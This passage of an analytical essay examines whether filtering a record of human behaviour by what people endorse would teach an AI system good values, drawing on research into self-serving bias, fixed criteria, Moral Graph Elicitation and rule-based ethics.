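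Such cases make it easier to believe that excused wrongs could do, on average, more than 111 times the harm of unexcused ones, the threshold above which the filter raised the average harm per act in the original example. One very harmful act can raise the average for excused wrongs a lot. If 79 of the 80 excused wrongs did 3 units of harm each, the last would need to do about 8,600 units for the average to reach 111. A marketing plan for an addictive drug could easily harm 8,600 people at least as badly as the manager harmed the clerk.

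Even past the threshold, the average hardly rises. The amount of harm the filter removes changes more. If all wrongs are equally harmful, the filter removes 60% of the total harm in the first record. If excused wrongs have an average harm of 111, it removes only 16%, although it deletes the same number of acts.

This would be hard to see if we judged the harm by what the agents say. Baumeister used the term "magnitude gap" for the difference between how serious a wrong seems to the person who did it and how serious it seems to the victim. In 1990 he and two colleagues had asked people to write about a time they had angered someone and a time someone had angered them. People tended to describe the anger they caused as an isolated incident with extenuating circumstances, and to describe lasting harm when they were the ones angered. The same people wrote both stories, so the difference didn't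 come from comparing cruel people with kind ones. But DePaulo and colleagues point out that, in research of this sort, the two roles also lead people to choose different incidents.

Organizations also divide the work, which could make people even more willing to endorse their part in it. If this raised the endorsement rate for excused wrongs from 0.85 to 0.95, and their average harm were still 111 units, the filter would remove only about 6% of the total harm. The average harm per act would rise from 9 units to about 10.

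## Whether a different endorsement question would reduce the effect

These estimates all assume that the designer asks people, some time after they act, whether they stand by what they did. A defender of the filter could reply that this is the wrong question, because the person who acted has the strongest motive to believe the excuse and has had time to get used to it. Someone else's verdict, or the same person's verdict at another time, might be more reliable.

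A new question helps only if it lowers the endorsement rate for excused wrongs proportionally more than the rate for good acts. In the invented record these rates are 0.85 and 0.95, so filtering multiplies the ratio of excused wrongs to good acts by 0.89. A stricter question may not lower that ratio further. If the designer asked people whether they were proud of each act, and every endorsement rate fell by half, the filter would keep 420 acts instead of 840, in the same proportions.

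### Asking someone else

Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people misjudge their own conduct both before and after they act. Beforehand, passion distorts their view. Afterwards they are calmer, but they dislike thinking ill of themselves, so they avoid looking at whatever might count against them. Smith thought people should try to see their conduct as an impartial spectator would.

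Telling people to be impartial may not be enough. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2014) describe an experiment by Dan Simon and two co-authors, in which participants investigated a cheating accusation for either the university or the accused student. The experimenters told them to be fair and objective, but their judgements still favoured the side they were working for. In a review of this research, Spamann (2024) notes that such bias persists even after people give up the role and no longer have a motive to distort anything.

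The spectator therefore has to be someone else, and the obvious choices are the people the act affected. *Uncertainty in Hiring Does Not Justify Affirmative Action*, by Mulligan, describes a common view that hiring a less qualified friend does an injustice to the best candidate, who deserves the job. That candidate is unlikely to endorse the decision.

But the people affected also have interests. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, cite an experiment about fair pay in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. On average, participants thought $35.24 was fair pay for the ten hours if they were told they had worked them, and $30.29 if the other person had. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found a similar bias in negotiators' judgements of a fair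 outcome. Appointing someone to speak for the victims might not remove this bias, since Stark and Milyavsky report that lawyers and law students make self-serving judgements of fairness even when they only represent one side.

Rejected applicants would probably refuse to endorse many fair appointments too. Suppose they endorsed 60% of the fair ones and 20% of the unfair ones. The filter would then multiply the odds that an appointment was unfair by 0.33. This is much better than the 0.89 from asking the manager, but the filter would also discard 40% of the fair appointments. If the applicants knew nothing about the person who got the job, they might endorse both kinds equally often, which would make asking them slightly worse than asking the manager.

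Outsiders with no stake in the decision avoid this problem, but they may find the excuse convincing. An article from SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, describes how participants judged employers' decisions to reject people with caring responsibilities. They considered mainly whether the responsibilities were relevant to the job, and gave less weight to whether the applicant could control them. Many outsiders might therefore endorse discrimination against carers because it seems good for business. Asking experts may not solve this either. Kim and colleagues (2021) cite research finding that professional ethicists' judgements about particular cases are as vulnerable to bias as other people's.

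### Asking before people know which side they are on

Another option is to ask people to judge a case before they know what they stand to gain. In 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer had pairs of participants negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit. Of the pairs who learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before reading the case file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned it afterwards. In their 1997 review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein attribute self-serving bias to selective evaluation of information, which would explain why reading the file first helps.

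Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, but the effect was substantially smaller.

Outside the laboratory, people usually know which side they are on. Babcock and colleagues point out that someone in a road accident knows from the start whether they are the victim. It is more practical to have people fix their criteria before they see the cases. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this in "Constructed Criteria" (2005), three studies on hiring. Participants assessed a man or a woman for a job such as chief of police. They treated whichever strengths the man happened to have, such as formal education or street experience, as more important for the job, though they didn't rate those strengths more highly. When participants had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's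 gender, the discrimination disappeared.

This finding is not secure enough to supply an endorsement rate. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues set out to test rival theories against earlier work on how people rationalize gender discrimination. One is that participants with liberal views favour women, and another is that participants guess what the study is about. If either is right, the bias that Uhlmann and Cohen observed could disappear or reverse with different participants.

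People also adjust their criteria outside hiring. Tierney and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment with future parents who believed that home care was better for children but planned to use day care. When these parents read about studies that used two different methods, they favoured whichever method suggested that day care did no harm.

The manager could set her criteria before the vacancy opens. Suppose she decides that an applicant's record should count twice as much as fit. The outsider scores 9 for record and 5 for fit, and her nephew scores 6 and 9. The outsider wins by 23 points to 21 under her rule. If she had chosen the weights after seeing the applications, she could have counted both criteria equally, and her nephew would have won by 15 to 14. If she hired her nephew, a designer who compared that choice with her earlier answer would exclude it from the behaviour the system learns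 from, even though she still endorsed it.

The manager could get round this by giving the outsider 2 for fit instead of 5, so the scores would have to come from someone who doesn't know which applicant is her nephew, or from the manager before she knows. Bribes in Gneezy's experiments similarly had no effect on judges who had already formed an opinion.

Fixing criteria in advance could also keep the filter from discarding some good acts. A manager who turns down her nephew and then feels disloyal might disown the decision, but it would match the rule she had set beforehand. The filter would keep more fair appointments and fewer unfair ones.

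This method works only for decisions that people can prepare for, and a designer can't apply it to a record of past behaviour unless people wrote down their criteria at the time. It also relies on the criteria being good. A manager who believes that family comes first will say so in advance. If anyone had asked Huck Finn before his journey, he would have said that a runaway should go back to his owner.

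### Arguing against one's own case

*Creating Convergence* tested whether people become less biased when they have to look for weaknesses in their own position. Babcock and colleagues gave 49 pairs of MBA students the same lawsuit, in which the plaintiff sought $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages and predicted what a judge would award. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. The outcome affected their course grades.

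Half the students first read a warning that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs.

| Outcome | No list | Listed their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

These effects are large, but the experiment was small. Without the list, 9 of 26 pairs failed to settle, compared with 1 of 23 with it. Loewenstein was more modest in a later interview. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, he said that listing the holes in one's own case helped a bit, but writing an essay about the other side's point of view didn't. Babcock and colleagues also report that telling people about the bias made no difference. Those who were told expected their opponents to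 be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

An endorsement filter could ask people to list the weaknesses of an act before they say whether they stand by it. The manager might write that the outsider had a better record, that she never defined "fit", and that she had known her nephew all his life. She might still approve of the hire, but this would be harder than if she were only asked whether she stood by it.

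Suppose the exercise lowered the endorsement rate from 0.85 to 0.50 for excused wrongs, from 0.95 to 0.90 for good acts and from 0.10 to 0.05 for unexcused wrongs. Excused wrongs would fall from 8.1% of the filtered record to 5.2%. This is a real improvement, although the mix of wrongs would be no better. Excused wrongs would still make up 87% of the wrongs that passed, because the exercise would also halve the number of unexcused wrongs that passed.

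The exercise may not work as well on endorsement as it did on predictions. The students guessed a figure that a judge had already chosen, and they earned a reward for accuracy. Nobody has a correct answer to compare with the manager's, and she gains nothing by admitting that she was unfair.

The exercise could also lead conscientious people to disown good acts. Huck could already list everything he thought was wrong with lying to protect Jim. Asking people to argue against their verdict, whatever it was, might not help him either. He would have to defend the lie, and on Bennett's reading he had no arguments for it, only sympathy for his friend.

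### Asking for the value behind the act

A designer could also ask people what they cared about when they chose, instead of asking about their acts. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) does this with a procedure called Moral Graph Elicitation. It defines a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, counting only what the person considers part of living well and leaving out what is merely useful.

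They tried the procedure with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants considered how a chatbot should answer one of three questions, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what mattered in answering it. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about the concerns behind it or about choices the person had made. About 97% of participants ended up with a "values card", a short list of what they would pay attention to.

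GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers chose the leading values using PageRank, a method originally designed to rank web pages. PageRank lets support build up along a chain. If people think B is wiser than A, and C is wiser than B, then C benefits from both judgements.

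In the abortion case, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. When participants saw which values others considered wiser or less wise than their own, 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position.

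The study did not include questions about people's own wrongs, so it doesn't show how endorsement rates would change. But there is some reason to expect the method to help, because excuses often appeal to good values. A salesman who sells overpriced insurance to elderly couples might say he gives them peace of mind. His card might mention noticing what worries customers and finding words that calm them. A system that learned from the card would try to reassure people, but the card would contain no instruction to overcharge them.

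The card may describe a value that didn't determine what he did. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people find it hard to make up a value they have never lived by, because they wouldn't know what to pay attention to. But the salesman calms worried customers every day. His value could also support the bad sale, since a customer who doesn't ask about the price is easier to reassure. Other participants might correct this by choosing a value such as helping customers understand what they are paying for.

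This method also gives up much of what made behaviour attractive as evidence, because the system learns from what people say they care about and uses their acts only as examples in an interview. Klingefjord and colleagues note that they had tested the procedure only in the United States, that GPT-4's stories might have swayed participants, and that they did not yet know whether users would prefer a model trained on the graph. They also say that the method may do poorly in situations where no humans have become wise.

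### Excuses that a whole society shares

Changing the question helps least when nearly everyone accepts the excuse. Smith observed that custom had made the ancient Greek practice of leaving unwanted infants to die so acceptable that even philosophers defended it. He complained that people often excuse a practice simply because it is common.

Greek parents could have fixed their criteria before the birth and still left the child to die. If they had listed the weaknesses of their decision, they might have mentioned grief but not injustice. Their neighbours would have approved, and the infant couldn't have given an opinion. A moral graph made by Greek citizens might have shown an arrow from pity for the child to concern for the household.

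Asking outsiders can even make the filter worse. People who commit a wrong sometimes have doubts that others don't share, because they remember their real motives. Suppose 70% of the managers in a trade stand by favouring relatives, but 90% of their colleagues see nothing wrong with it. Asking the colleagues instead of the managers would raise the endorsement rate from 70% to 90%.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen drew on Smith's idea of a spectator to argue that people should listen to judgements from distant societies, whose members don't share the local prejudices. This could work well against an excuse limited to one country or profession, but it can't help with one that the distant judges also accept. They may also condemn harmless customs they don't understand, which would lower the endorsement rate for good acts.

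### Rules that do not depend on endorsement

Robert Goodin's essay "Laundering Preferences" (1986) distinguishes two ways for societies to handle objectionable preferences when making decisions. Input filters leave certain preferences out of the decision, while output filters rule out certain results whatever people prefer, as constitutional rights do. An endorsement filter is an input filter that lets people choose which of their own acts to exclude.

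Goodin argued that laundering preferences can be compatible with respecting them, because people may want others to ignore some of their desires. Public decisions also encourage people to set aside selfish aims, for much the same reason that Elster's constitutional delegates had to appeal to the common good. Both points apply best to desires that people would be embarrassed to defend. They apply less well to a preference for hiring someone who "fits", because the person who has it sees no need to launder it.

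An output filter doesn't have this weakness. If a designer deleted every case of a manager hiring a relative, the nephew's appointment would be removed, whatever anyone thought of it. But the rule would also delete cases where the relative was the best applicant, and it would miss a manager who hired an old friend.

Kim and colleagues propose more general rules in their 2021 paper. Their hybrid system represents a decision as an action plan of the form "If the facts are such-and-such, then do A". It tests the plan against principles of generalization, utility and autonomy, written in formal logic. Each principle implies a factual claim that must be true for the plan to be ethical. Machine learning helps establish whether the claim is true, but it isn't used to choose the principles.

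The generalization principle requires, roughly, that someone's reasons for an act would still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. A manager's plan to hire relatives and describe them as the best fit would probably fail this test, even if every manager endorsed it. If every manager with a relative to place did this, employers would soon stop believing claims about fit, and the plan would no longer work.

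However, the result depends on how the system describes the plan. The manager would say that her plan was to hire whoever suited the team best, and that plan passes easily. To reject her description, the system would need evidence that she follows a different plan, such as a series of appointments where fit mattered only when a relative had applied. It would have to infer her motives, and the excuse could mislead it at that stage too.

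Using explicit principles also means giving up the original aim of learning values without writing them down. Somebody must choose the principles, and Kim and colleagues explain their choices only briefly and don't try to defend them in full. This may be acceptable, since Armstrong and Mindermann's results imply that every system needs some normative assumption, and a small penalty for hostility worked well in the Twitter study. But a penalty like that covers only wrongs that somebody has already recognized, and people are least likely to recognize the wrongs that their whole society excuses.
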